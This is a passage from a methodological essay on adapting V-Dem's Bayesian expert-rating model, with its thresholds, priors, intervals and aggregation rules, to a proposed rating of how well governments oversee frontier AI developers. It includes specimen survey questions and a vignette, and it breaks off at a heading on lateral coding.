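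The thresholds have priors at three levels. Each expert's threshold lies near the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average lies near a world average, both with a spread of 0.2. The world average has a wide prior, with mean 0 and a spread of 6, because nobody knows in advance where on the latent scale the typical expert will start saying "probably".

V-Dem tested whether traits such as age, sex and education predict how experts score. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts judging more harshly. British experts may well be harder on British oversight than foreigners are. Grouping the thresholds by country makes sense because the model can then use data on a few experts on a country to help estimate their colleagues' thresholds.

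How tight 0.2 is depends on whether it is a variance or a standard deviation. Pemstein and colleagues call it a variance, but their published code passes it to a function that expects a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, the strict expert in the example, whose thresholds are 0.5 too high, is 2.5 standard deviations from the country's average, which the model treats as rare. If it is a variance, the same expert is only about 1.1 standard deviations away. Either way, the model assumes that experts do not differ enormously in strictness. Pemstein and colleagues chose the figure after much experimentation, admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, and hope to relax it.

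The remaining prior is for z, the country's level. The usual choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every country, but V-Dem got odd results when it tried this. The estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013 and 2014, the only years in which every expert agreed that there were no political killings. Little information linked Dutch experts to the rest of the world, so the model pulled the country's estimate towards the global average.

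V-Dem now gives each country-year its own starting point, calculated from the raw scores. Experts rate their confidence in each score on a scale up to 100, and V-Dem weights the scores by these ratings. Suppose five experts answer 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2, with confidence of 80, 60, 90, 50 and 70. The weighted average is 940/350, or 2.69. If the average over all country-years is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, the starting point is (2.69 − 1.6)/1.2, or about 0.9. The prior for this country-year is a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1. With these priors, the Dutch estimates for 2013 and 2014 were the highest of any period.

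The drawback of this solution is that the prior does not correct for strictness. It works like an extra expert with β = 1 whose estimate is the raw average. If the five real experts each have β = 1, the extra one supplies a sixth of the information. If they each have β = 0.5, it supplies 44%. The same scores also enter the calculation twice, through the prior and through the model of how experts answer. When experts are unsure about a subject, the result could be close to the simple average that the model was supposed to improve on.

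It also limits the correction for countries whose experts are strict. If every expert on a country is strict and none has rated anything else, their raw average is low, so the prior starts low, and the data contain nothing to correct it. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot detect such differences where experts on different countries have little in common. V-Dem deals with this by having some experts rate several countries (bridge and lateral coding) and by having them score the same invented cases (anchoring vignettes).

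Standards can also differ between generations of experts. The historians who rate the period before 1900 also score 1900 to 1920, and many give those years higher marks than the experts on the modern period do, probably because they are comparing 1910 with the nineteenth century rather than the present. V-Dem corrects the prior by the average difference in the overlapping years. It also asks new recruits to score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 before recent years, which seems to bring their standards closer to those of longer-serving experts.

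Ratings of AI oversight would run into the same problem within a few years. An expert who joined in 2030 might consider the best regimes of 2024 far too weak, while one who rated them at the time might remember them as a big step forward. Asking each new recruit to score 2024 and 2026 as well would take little extra work and show how much their standards differ from those of earlier experts.

### Why unchanged years count once

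Experts often give a country the same score for decades, and V-Dem's website lets them click and drag one score across many years. Five experts might agree about political killings in a northern European country for 70 years in a row, though each may have made only one judgment. If the model counted every year as a separate observation, it would estimate from this agreement that all five were highly reliable.

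V-Dem therefore treats any period in which no expert changes a score as a single observation. Suppose five experts rate a country's AI oversight from 2023 to 2026. If none of them changes a score, V-Dem counts one observation. If one expert moves from 2 to 3 in 2025, it counts two, one covering 2023 to 2024 and the other covering 2025 to 2026.

The rule widens the intervals, perhaps too much, since some experts may have thought about each decade separately. Pemstein and colleagues would rather have intervals that are too wide than too narrow. The rule also gives more weight to experts who rate several countries, because long unchanged stretches in their home country no longer outweigh their comparisons between countries. One weakness is that an expert who covered only part of a stretch counts as having rated all of it.

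Another option is to assume that a country's level in one year is close to its level the year before. Pemstein and colleagues tried this and dropped it because it smoothed over sudden changes. Germany's high scores after 1945 pulled up the estimates for the Holocaust years, even though every expert had put those years in the lowest category. A rating of AI oversight has the same reason to avoid smoothing, because a government can change its oversight regime in a day, as the United States did with its export-control directive in June 2026.

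### How the width of the interval depends on reliability

Statisticians measure the information in an estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. When independent pieces of evidence point to the same quantity, their precisions add up. The prior for z has a variance of 1, so it contributes a precision of 1. An expert with errors of standard deviation 1/β has a variance of 1/β² and contributes a precision of β². If we knew what each expert perceived, the remaining uncertainty about z would be

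standard deviation = 1/√(1 + sum of β² over the experts)

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√6, or 0.41, for five experts with β = 1 and 1/√2.25, or 0.67, for five with β = 0.5. It would take twenty experts with β = 0.5 to match five with β = 1, so recruiting careful experts helps much more than recruiting many.

Pemstein and colleagues print a different formula, in which each expert contributes β instead of β². It gives 0.53 for the five less reliable experts, which is too low, and 0.30 for five experts with β = 2, where the right answer is 0.22. The two formulas agree only when β = 1. The printed formula would be correct if β stood for 1/σ², but the paper defines it as 1/σ. The same mistake affects the weights. On the scale of z, an expert with β = 1 should count four times as much as one with β = 0.5, not twice as much.

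This is very probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the scores, because the published code never uses the formula. The code works directly from the probabilities of each answer, where an expert's information does grow with the square of β. But a new rating built from the printed equations would have the wrong intervals.

The model has only the experts' answers, which carry slightly less information than their perceptions because an answer of 2 shows only that the perception fell between two thresholds. If the thresholds are known and five experts with β = 1 all answer 2, the standard deviation is about 0.42, compared with 0.41 if their perceptions were known. Uncertainty about the thresholds increases it further, and hiring more experts from the same country won't remove that uncertainty if they might all share the same strictness.

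Disagreement among the experts on one country does little to widen that country's interval. If five experts answer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard deviation of the country's estimate is about 0.43, practically the same as when they all answer 2. Pemstein and colleagues write that greater disagreement leads to greater uncertainty, but this happens mainly through reliability. Experts who often disagree with their colleagues get lower values of the reliability parameter β, which widens the intervals for every country-year they rate. For a rating of AI oversight, it would make sense to publish the individual scores too, so that readers can see when one expert answered 0 and another 4.

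### How V-Dem computes the result

Estimating the countries' levels requires knowing the experts' thresholds and reliabilities, and vice versa, so V-Dem estimates them all together using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In this method, a computer moves through possible combinations of values for these unknowns, visiting each region in proportion to its probability given the scores and the priors.

For each question, V-Dem runs four such chains of 10,000 steps. It discards the first 1,000 steps of each chain, which may still reflect the starting point, and keeps every 20th step after that. This leaves 450 draws from each chain and 1,800 in total. Each draw is a complete set of values for all countries, years and experts. If the chains have not converged for more than 5% of the latent scores, V-Dem runs them for longer, up to 200,000 steps in rare cases. A question can take from a couple of hours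 to several days to run, and V-Dem has more than 200 questions. A rating of AI oversight would have far fewer experts, so computing power would not be an obstacle.

### Three forms of output

For any country-year, the 1,800 draws form a distribution of plausible values of z. V-Dem publishes the result in three forms.

V-Dem's main version of the score is the median of the draws on the latent scale. V-Dem recommends it for statistical analysis, but it is hard to interpret on its own, because a score of 0.75 has no obvious meaning to someone who has only read the questionnaire.

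The ordinal version gives whichever answer on the original scale best fits the country. To find it, V-Dem compares each draw of z with the world-average thresholds. If those are -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a country at 0.75 gets a 3. This score is easy to read, but a country that barely reaches "probably" gets the same score as one that almost reaches "almost certainly".

The third version is a decimal on the original scale. It averages the possible answers, weighting each by the probability that a typical expert would give it. A country with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3 gets 3.9. The invented country at z = 0.75 would get about 2.7, the average for the typical expert above. Most readers would find this version easiest, and it usually correlates at 0.98 or more with the latent score. But the steps are not equal, so moving from 1.0 to 1.5 may take more or less improvement than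 moving from 1.5 to 2.0. Different mixtures of probabilities can also produce the same decimal.

V-Dem combines several questions into an index without losing the uncertainty. It takes 600 draws for each question, runs a factor analysis (a method for finding what several measures have in common) on each of the 600 sets, and pools the results. For its Electoral Democracy Index, V-Dem combines five such parts by averaging two numbers, their weighted average and their product. Coppedge and colleagues see good arguments for both methods and no strong reason to prefer one.

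The agency described earlier would probably notice a dangerous model but probably could not stop its release. The same method would give it a score of about 0.30, halfway between the average of 0.50 and the product of 0.09. That is better than the average, but still more than three times the chance that the agency would both notice the model and stop its release.

### What a 68% interval means

V-Dem publishes each score with a credible interval, the shortest range that contains 68% of the probability. If the distribution is roughly normal, the interval extends about one standard deviation on either side of the estimate. Even if the model's assumptions hold, there is about a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it.

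Many readers are used to 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide as 68% intervals. With five experts and β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.67, so a country estimated at 0.75 would have a 68% interval from about 0.1 to 1.4 and a 95% interval from about -0.6 to 2.1. If the thresholds are one unit apart, the 95% interval includes parts of four of the five answers, from "probably not" to "almost certainly".

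V-Dem tells readers that if the intervals of two estimates do not overlap, the difference is not a result of measurement error. The 2018 brief added that the difference "is real". Pemstein and colleagues call non-overlap a reasonable rule of thumb and recommend calculating the probability of a difference directly.

Suppose two countries' estimates are independent and have the same standard deviation, s. Their 68% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 2s apart. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of s√2, so a gap of 2s is 1.41 standard deviations, and the probability that the higher country is ahead is 0.92. If one estimate is much more precise than the other, the probability when the intervals just separate can be as low as 0.84. Non-overlapping intervals therefore give good odds that the higher country is ahead, but they don't guarantee the 95% confidence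 that many readers would assume.

The rule also requires large gaps when experts are unsure. With a standard deviation of 0.41, two countries must be 0.82 apart before their intervals separate. With 0.67, they must be 1.33 apart, which is wider than a whole answer category in the example.

### Is one country ahead of another?

One country can probably be ahead of another even when their intervals overlap. Suppose country A scores 0.9 and country B scores 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their intervals run from 0.4 to 1.4 and from -0.1 to 0.9, so they overlap a lot. The difference between the scores is 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71. The difference is therefore 0.71 standard deviations, and the probability that A is ahead is F(0.71), or 0.76.

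Whether a probability of 0.76 is enough depends on the decision. A regulator who could send only one team abroad to learn from a better system might reasonably choose A. A newspaper should not report that A has overtaken B, because that claim would be wrong about one time in four. A ranking would put A above B without showing the probability.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The 1,800 draws make this assumption unnecessary. Each draw contains a value for A and a value for B, so one can count the draws in which A is higher. If that happens in 1,368 of them, the probability is 0.76. The same method can give probabilities that pairs of intervals can't, such as the probability that a country is among the top three.

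Comparisons over time within one country are usually safer than comparisons between countries. The same experts tend to rate both years, so if they are all too strict, the error largely cancels out when you subtract one estimate from the other, but it doesn't cancel between countries with different experts. V-Dem's table of recommended uses lists the bounds of the interval for evaluating differences over time within a country. For AI oversight, the claim that Britain improved between 2024 and 2026 could therefore be much firmer than the claim that Britain is ahead of France, even if the intervals look the same.

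When five experts rate each question, replacing one or two of them can change the estimate even if nothing has changed in the country. Pemstein and colleagues note that a change in one expert's score matters more when three other experts rate the question than when five others do.

### What the interval covers and what it leaves out

The interval accounts for the number of experts, their reliability and differences in how they use the scale, but it can be misleading if the model's assumptions are wrong. The model assumes that each expert applies the same thresholds everywhere, though Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might use different thresholds for different countries. An expert on AI policy could easily demand more evidence before answering "probably" for China than for Canada. The model also assumes that the experts' errors are independent of each other. If they have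 all read the same mistaken report, the model treats their agreement as evidence of reliability and narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The interval also doesn't show whether the experts were asked the right question. For the invented item, experts judge whether the agency would find out about a dangerous model in time. A country could get a high score with a narrow interval even if its agency had no power to stop the release. Another team that defined oversight as the power to stop a release could ask equally good experts and get an equally narrow interval much lower on the scale, because it was measuring something different.

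## What would the experts be asked?

Oversight could mean knowing about a dangerous model, being able to stop its release, or something else. Instead of choosing one meaning, the question writers could split oversight into parts that experts score separately.

Aviation provides a precedent for rating national oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee air safety. Its manual for national authorities, *Doc 9734 Part A*, divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements. ICAO's *Effective implementation (EI)* describes the audit score as a measure of a state's oversight capability and its compliance with ICAO's provisions. No international auditor inspects the agencies that oversee frontier AI, so a rating would have to combine published facts with expert judgment.

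### Eight parts of oversight

A rating could cover the eight parts below. Staff can look up some facts about each, but no part consists only of facts.

| Part | Facts to look up | Judgments to ask experts for |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of what developers are building | Duties to notify the government, published testing agreements | What officials actually learn, and when |
| Technical capacity | Staff numbers, budget, published evaluations | Whether staff could spot a danger that the developer had missed or hidden |
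| Legal power to require changes or stop a release | Statutes and decrees | Whether an older law would hold up against a new kind of model |
| Use of that power | Orders, fines, delayed releases | Whether the government would act against an important company |
| Incident reporting | Reporting duties, deadlines, number of reports | Whether companies report the incidents that embarrass them |
| Independence from the firms | Funding, rules on changing jobs between agency and industry | Whether companies shape the agency's decisions |
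| Protection of model weights | Security standards, known thefts | Which attackers could still steal the weights |
| Emergency response | Published plans, exercises | Whether the government could act within hours |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards.

Legal power is closest to a pure fact, but even here a lawyer may have to judge whether, for example, export-control law covers a model that nobody had imagined when the law passed. V-Dem has a procedure that would suit such cases. According to Coppedge and colleagues, its staff look up certain facts in advance, show them to the experts and ask how confident they are that the facts are correct.

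For the other parts, the facts are mostly indirect evidence. V-Dem similarly has its staff record whether international monitors attended an election, but asks experts to judge the election authority's autonomy and capacity in two separate questions (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025, *V-Dem Codebook v15*). Separate questions matter for AI too, because an agency that hires from the developers may understand their models better but be less willing to act against them. A single question about the agency's quality would hide this difference.

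Protecting model weights is mainly the developers' job, so experts should rate only what the government requires, checks or helps with. The survey by Mechkova and colleagues has a useful scale, which rates a government's cyber security by the attackers it can handle, from those who rely on common passwords to highly skilled ones. For model weights, the scale could run from a careless employee to a foreign intelligence service.

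Few people could answer questions on all eight parts. Very few of V-Dem's experts cover more than four of its 15 subject areas, so V-Dem splits its questionnaire into separate surveys. An AI rating would probably need one survey for lawyers and regulators and another for people who know about testing and security.

### What a good question looks like

V-Dem's question on political killings, which Pemstein and colleagues use as their main example, defines them as killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to eliminate political opponents. Experts then choose one of five levels. At the lowest, killings are systematic and top leaders typically incite and approve them. At the second, killings are frequent and leaders do not actively work to prevent them. At the third, killings are occasional and leaders typically do not approve them. At the fourth, there are only a few isolated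 cases, and at the fifth there are none.

These descriptions help because an expert can compare them with events. The question also has a flaw to avoid. Most levels describe both how common killings are and what leaders do about them, so a country with frequent killings whose leaders are trying to stop them does not fit any level.

Here is a specimen question about sight, written in the same manner but with only one thing changing from level to level.

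*What do government officials know about the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model before its developer releases it?*

Clarification: Dangerous capabilities are those that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. Consider every company that trains frontier models in the jurisdiction. If officials know more about some companies than others, answer for the company they know least about. Count information that companies share voluntarily.

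- 0: Officials know only what the company publishes or journalists report.
- 1: The company tells officials about dangerous capabilities, but it chooses what to share and officials see no test results.
- 2: Officials see the results of the company's own tests but do not test the model themselves.
- 3: Officials test the model themselves, but not models that the company uses only internally.
- 4: Officials also test models that the company uses only internally, before the company puts them to work.

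Experts would be told to answer for the least-known company because a single developer could cause a catastrophe. Without this instruction, an expert rating a country with four open companies and one secretive one would have to decide for themselves how to average them.

The second sample question is about using power. Governments rarely have to decide whether to stop a release, so if experts were asked how often governments stop one, the answer would be zero almost everywhere. Mechkova and colleagues also ask what a government could do, and this question extends that to what it would do.

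*Suppose officials concluded that a frontier model was too dangerous to release, and the developer refused to delay it. What would the government do?*

Clarification: Assume that the developer is one of the country's most valuable technology companies. Base your answer on how the government has treated such companies before, not only on what the law allows.

- 0: It would do nothing, or would raise its concerns only in private.
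- 1: It would object publicly but take no formal action.
- 2: It would take formal action, but the company would release the model before the action took effect.
- 3: It would delay the release, but give way to pressure from the company before officials were satisfied.
- 4: It would prevent the release until officials were satisfied that the danger had been dealt with.

Legal power needs its own score, because a government with a strong statute could still get a 0, and one that had to improvise with an old law could get a 4.

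Neither question is ready to use. V-Dem's team and outside scholars reviewed its questions over two years, and in 2011 V-Dem ran a pilot in which more than 120 experts scored 12 countries, one easy and one hard case from each of six regions. The results led to revisions. A pilot for AI could include a government that publishes a lot and one that publishes almost nothing, to see whether experts on the less open government can answer the questions at all.

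### Why "mostly effective" fails

It would be much quicker to ask experts how effective a country's oversight of frontier AI is, on a scale from 0 ("not effective") through "slightly", "somewhat" and "mostly" to 4 ("fully effective").

Suppose officials test the models of four out of five companies. Ana answers "mostly effective" because officials test most of the companies. Tom agrees on every fact but answers "slightly effective" because the fifth company could cause a catastrophe by itself. On the specimen question about sight, both would look up what officials know about the fifth company and choose the same level.

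If Tom is simply stricter than Ana everywhere, V-Dem's model can correct for it by estimating a higher threshold for Tom. The correction fails if the two mean different things by "effective". Suppose Ana has testing in mind and Tom has the law in mind, and they rate two countries:

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Country with good testing and weak laws | 3 | 1 |
| Country with poor testing and strong laws | 1 | 3 |

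A threshold can make an expert harsher or more lenient about every country, but it can't reverse the order of two countries. If two experts ranked a pair of countries in opposite orders, the model would have to treat the disagreement as random error, and the resulting score would measure neither testing nor law.

Numbers don't always solve the problem of vague words. Mechkova and colleagues ask what share of domestic internet access a government could shut down, with levels at roughly a quarter, a half, three quarters and all. Fractions work for millions of connections, but they would be too crude for a country with two or three frontier developers, and companies differ too much for a simple count to be useful.

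### A vignette near a threshold

Even described levels leave some room for interpretation, so V-Dem also asks experts to score invented cases. These anchoring vignettes name no country or year, which stops experts from scoring a reputation. Pemstein and colleagues try to write each vignette to fall near the boundary between two levels. This one belongs to the specimen question about sight:

*Three companies in this country train frontier models. A government institute has agreements with all of them. Two of the companies let institute staff test each new model for a month before its release. The third sends the institute the results of its own tests. Institute staff may also send the third company questions to put to its model, and company employees run them and return the answers. None of the companies gives the institute access to models that it uses only internally.*

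The answer depends on the third company, which falls between 2 and 3. Officials choose some of the tests, which suggests a 3, but they never use the model themselves and have to trust the company's account of what it did, which suggests a 2. If two experts are equally reliable (β = 1), one whose threshold for a 3 lies at this point will answer 3 or higher half the time, and one whose threshold is half a point higher will do so 31% of the time. The vignette therefore helps distinguish strict experts from lenient ones. A vignette in which officials clearly knew nothing would be much less useful, because almost everyone would answer 0.

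### How V-Dem turns several questions into one number

The model for combining experts' ratings assumes one hidden trait behind each question, which is reasonable for a narrow question such as what officials know before a release. Combining questions requires a second assumption, which may fit oversight differently than it fits democracy.

V-Dem first sorts questions into groups that, according to theory, reflect the same concept. It then combines each group with a Bayesian factor analysis, which assumes that every question in the group depends on one underlying trait, x:

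score on question j = aⱼ + bⱼx + error

Here aⱼ is the typical score on the question and bⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the score varies with x. The analysis estimates x and the loadings together from the scores. Questions whose scores rise and fall together across countries get high loadings.

A question's loading, b, strongly affects its weight in the estimate of x. If all the scores have a variance of 1, the weight is proportional to b/(1 − b²). A loading of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.9/0.19, or 4.7, and a loading of 0.3 gives 0.3/0.91, or 0.33, so the first question counts about 14 times as much as the second.

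Suppose rich countries with large civil services tend to have good testing, incident reporting and emergency plans, while legal power depends on which party last won an election. Legal power would get a low loading because it does not vary with the rest, so it would hardly affect the combined score, even though it might decide whether a dangerous model gets out. It might even be negatively correlated with the other parts, if governments that cooperate closely with companies see less need for laws. V-Dem's version of the analysis does not allow negative loadings, so the loading would then fall to nearly zero.

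Factor analysis is therefore suitable for combining several questions about the same part, such as three about sight, but not for combining sight with legal power. V-Dem likewise switches from factor analysis to explicit formulas at the higher levels, where the parts of democracy are more distinct.

V-Dem converts the result of each factor analysis to a scale from 0 to 1 using the cumulative normal distribution, so an average country-year gets about 0.5. Doing the same in an AI rating could mislead readers, because the average government would get about 0.5 even if it did almost nothing about frontier AI. An AI rating should instead report the answer level, or the probability that a country has reached a given level.

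### A sum or a chain?

Coppedge and colleagues describe two ways to combine parts into a whole. If every part is necessary, one should multiply them, since a zero anywhere makes the product zero. For example, it matters little that all adults can vote if the opposition can't stand for election. If strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, one should add them. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections before 1971, but people there could still organise, protest and read independent newspapers, so it was more democratic than Italy under Mussolini.

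V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is halfway between the two. Its weighted average gives elected officials and suffrage an eighth each and the other three parts a quarter each, because a country can score high on the first two just by having the right formal institutions. The same reasoning would give legal power less weight than sight or technical capacity.

There is a strong case for treating AI oversight as a chain, because officials have to know about a dangerous model, understand the danger, have some way to stop the release and be willing to use it. But some links have substitutes. A company may delay a model because a respected agency asks it to, even if the agency has no legal power. A whistleblower may tell officials what a weak testing programme missed. Emergency response backs up all the earlier links, though poorly if the harm is irreversible.

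The choice of rule can change the ranking completely. Suppose three countries have the following scores from 0 to 1:

| Country | Sight | Technical capacity | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Four ways of combining the scores give four different rankings:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.600 | A, B, C |
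| Half average, half product (V-Dem's rule with equal weights) | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.408 | B, A, C |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.224 | 0.216 | B, C, A |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C, B, A |

Country A has excellent testers who can't stop anything. It ranks first by average score but last by the product of its scores or by its lowest score.

For democracy, the choice of formula makes less difference. Coppedge and colleagues tried several alternatives to theirs, including pure addition and pure multiplication, and the results correlated with the official index at 0.94 to 0.99. They explain that a country that scores well on one variable usually scores well on most of the others. Nobody knows whether this is true of AI oversight. Even if it is, two indices that correlate at 0.95 across the whole world could still rank the few countries readers care about most very differently.

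Another problem with multiplication is that the result depends on how finely one divides the subject. A country that scores 0.8 on every part gets 0.51 if there are three parts and 0.17 if there are eight. Splitting sight into "sight of released models" and "sight of internal models" would therefore lower nearly every country's score without adding any information. Taking the lowest score is less sensitive to this, but it ignores all the other parts, and the lowest-scoring part may be the one with the fewest and least certain answers.

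### One score or several

V-Dem publishes five main indices for different ideas of democracy rather than a single score. It gave up on full indices for two more, majoritarian and consensual democracy, because it found no coherent way to measure them. In International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook, Version 10* (2026), the highest level of aggregation is the attribute, a broad category of democracy, so each country gets several scores.

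The argument for a single number is practical. Journalists report rankings, ministers react to them, and researchers who want to know whether oversight has any effect need a variable for their analysis. If the people running the rating don't combine the parts, someone else will, probably by taking a simple average.

Still, publishing the eight scores should come first, because the parts need different remedies: country A needs a law, for example, while country C needs almost everything. Separate scores also let readers check for trade-offs, such as whether agencies that are closer to companies see more and act less. If a combined score is necessary, it would make sense to limit it to the links in the chain (sight, technical capacity, legal power and willingness to use it), publish the formula and show the ranking under at least one other rule for combining the scores.

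### Who gets a score?

V-Dem rates territories that have some autonomy or are governed differently from other territories. *V-Dem Country Coding Units v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) therefore has separate entries for Hong Kong and China, but none for the EU or any US state.

For frontier AI, the same principle makes the EU the natural unit for rating legal power, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Rating the 27 member states separately would produce 27 nearly identical scores, and the statistical model would count them as 27 separate pieces of evidence. But police, intelligence and emergency services are mostly national, so experts would have to rate emergency response country by country. France's profile could then show EU scores for some parts and French scores for others, each labeled.

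Rating the EU also requires deciding which developers count. The sample question about sight covers companies that train frontier models in the jurisdiction, but most models Europeans use come from elsewhere. The EU would need a second version for companies that release models in the EU.

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make rules for AI developers. Experts could be asked what constrains a developer based in the country, whichever level of government imposes the constraint. The law on frontier developers that California passed in 2025 would then count towards the American score. V-Dem similarly treats Eritrea as one unit under changing rulers, with a continuous series that covers its time as an Italian colony, under British administration, in a federation with Ethiopia, as part of Ethiopia and as an independent state.

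A single score hides the fact that a developer in Texas may face fewer rules than one in California. If state rules become very different, California should have its own entry, since several leading developers have their headquarters there.

Developers' voluntary commitments should count only when the government gets something from them. If a company lets officials test its models before release, officials learn more whether or not a law requires the testing, and the specimen question gives credit for that. A company's private promise to be careful gives officials no information and should not raise the country's score. Otherwise the rating would repeat the mistake of the Global Index for AI Safety, in which Britain's score depended partly on Google DeepMind's safety strategy.

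Companies can also end voluntary access suddenly, so it would help to record how much of the arrangement depends on their goodwill. Mechkova and colleagues ask a similar question about online content, namely how far the state does the monitoring itself and how far it leaves this to private companies. For AI, staff could record whether a law requires each form of access, so that readers could see which scores depend on companies' continued cooperation.

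### Oversight, or oversight for the danger present?

A country without frontier developers does not need a large testing institute, so a scale that measured oversight in absolute terms would give New Zealand a low score for lacking something it has little use for. V-Dem's survey software shows questions about elections only for the years in which a country held one. Similarly, experts on a country without frontier developers could skip the questions about testing developers' models and protecting their weights, and those entries would be blank in the published table, not zero.

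The country would still need scores for incident reporting and emergency response, because a foreign model could help someone attack it.

A more ambitious approach would measure oversight relative to the danger, so that a country scored well if its oversight was adequate for the developers it had. This is closer to what people want to know. The United States could have the best oversight in the world and also the largest shortfall, because so many of the leading developers are there. Zeng and colleagues base the AGILE Index on a similar idea, that governance should keep pace with AI development.

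But a relative score can rise even if oversight doesn't improve. If a country's only frontier developer moved abroad, the country's score would rise while its agency stayed the same. The amount of danger is also uncertain and disputed, so the error in measuring it would add to the error in measuring oversight.

Dividing oversight by danger would be worse, because the zero on a latent scale is arbitrary. Suppose country X scores 1 for oversight and 0.5 for danger, and country Y scores 3 and 2. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so X looks better. If the team added many lower-scoring countries to the data, all four scores could rise by 2 even though neither X nor Y had changed. The ratios would then be 1.2 and 1.25, and Y would look better.

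It seems best to publish oversight and danger side by side. V-Dem similarly treats economic development as a background variable, because it may affect democracy but is not part of the definition of democracy. For AI, the background variables could include the number of frontier developers in a country and the computing power available to them. Readers could then compare countries that face similar dangers.

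Even an absolute scale would be relative to the frontier, because both example questions refer to frontier models, which keep advancing. An agency that could test every important model in 2024 might drop from a 3 to a 2 by 2026 if its staff and tools stayed the same. Experts should know that this is intended, or some will keep giving the agency a 3 because it has not got worse.

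## Are there enough countries, years and experts?

V-Dem's model can correct for differences between experts because many experts have scored many cases. Frontier AI oversight has few experts and few cases. Copying V-Dem's design, with separate experts for each country, would leave the model too little data to make that correction. Having the same people score every jurisdiction requires far fewer experts but loses some inside knowledge.

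### How small the field is

V-Dem divides its 4,200 experts among many subjects, so it is fairer to look at a single question. In the 2016 data that Marquardt and Pemstein studied, 1,171 experts scored political killings in 174 countries, and almost all covered every year since 1900 for their main country.

The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index of AI developers come from only the United States, China and Europe. A few other jurisdictions, such as South Korea, have relevant laws, but hardly any government had an agency or rules specifically for frontier AI before 2023. A generous count of ten jurisdictions over four years would give 40 cases.

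There are also few qualified experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 100 AI experts from around the world to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. A rating with five experts on law and five on testing for each of ten jurisdictions would also need 100 people, and they would have to know how a particular government works as well as the technology. Many of the people who know an agency well work for it or for the companies it oversees, which gives them a conflict of interest.

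For a question with five possible answers, V-Dem's model estimates five numbers for each expert: four thresholds and a reliability. Suppose 50 experts, spread across ten jurisdictions, each score their own for four years. The model would have 200 scores to estimate 250 numbers about the experts and 40 levels of oversight, one for each jurisdiction and year. If 12 experts scored all ten jurisdictions instead, it would have 480 scores to estimate only 100 unknowns. Both designs would give the model fewer observations than these counts suggest, because it treats a run of unchanged years as one observation.

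A Bayesian model will still produce estimates when it has more unknowns than scores, but those estimates will depend largely on the priors.

### Why experts need cases in common

The model can't detect strictness that all of a country's experts share. If Britain's true level and all the British experts' thresholds were 0.5 higher, the experts' answers would not change. To separate true level from shared strictness, someone has to score both Britain and another country, or British and foreign experts have to score the same case.

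One such link provides little evidence. Suppose Marta scores both Britain and France with a reliability (β) of 1. Her strictness cancels out when we compare her two perceptions, but each perception contains an error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between them therefore has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, which is wider than an answer category in the earlier examples. Averaging over eight experts like Marta would reduce it to 0.5.

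V-Dem's prior is much firmer. If the 0.2 in the published model is a standard deviation, the prior implies that the average strictness of two countries' experts typically differs by 0.28. With five local experts in each country, Marta's scores would then move the model only about 3% of the way from its assumption of equal strictness to the difference she perceives. If the 0.2 is a variance, the typical difference is 0.63, and her scores would move the model about 14% of the way.

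The Netherlands, whose estimate drifted towards the world average under V-Dem's original prior, shows that having few links between experts harms comparisons between countries more than comparisons over time within one country. Pemstein and colleagues analysed the same Dutch scores on political killings using simple averages, the model with the old prior and the model with the new one. With simple averages, the 95% intervals for all periods overlapped, even for the Nazi occupation. With either prior, the model put the occupation clearly below the other periods. But the choice of prior affected how the Netherlands compared with the rest of the world in peacetime, because the Dutch experts had few links to anyone else.

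V-Dem's data for 1789 to 1900 are probably the closest precedent for rating AI oversight, because most of the 91 countries have only one expert for the whole period. V-Dem had these experts score vignettes, and about a third of the experts also scored three other countries for a single year. The model groups each expert's thresholds with those of modern experts on the same country or its successor, so the estimates for a historian of Prussia draw on those for experts on Germany.

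Even so, the estimates often jump slightly where the modern experts' scores begin, and Pemstein and colleagues advise caution about changes around that point. All these corrections also rely on the period after 1900, which has more experts, and AI oversight has no comparable period.

### Bridge coding

V-Dem uses three kinds of link. One is bridge coding, in which an expert on one country also scores a second country over many years. These scores enter the model like any others. Because the model groups thresholds by country, they also affect the estimates for the expert's compatriots. If a British expert is strict when scoring France, the model will estimate that other British experts are a little stricter too.

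Most of V-Dem's experts can score only a few countries, and many don't feel comfortable judging any but their own. In Marquardt and Pemstein's data on political killings, the typical country shared at least one expert with 22 others, but many of these links were based on a single year. About 11% of countries had links to five or fewer others, and 4% had none.

It also matters which countries the experts score in common. Suppose the experts on each of ten jurisdictions also scored the next one on a list. A comparison between the first and the last would pass through nine links. If each link had an independent error of 0.5, the combined error would be 1.5 (0.5 × √9). If all the experts instead scored their own jurisdiction and Britain, any two of the others would be only two links apart, and the error would be 0.71. But every comparison would then depend on foreign experts being able to judge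 Britain.

### Lateral coding

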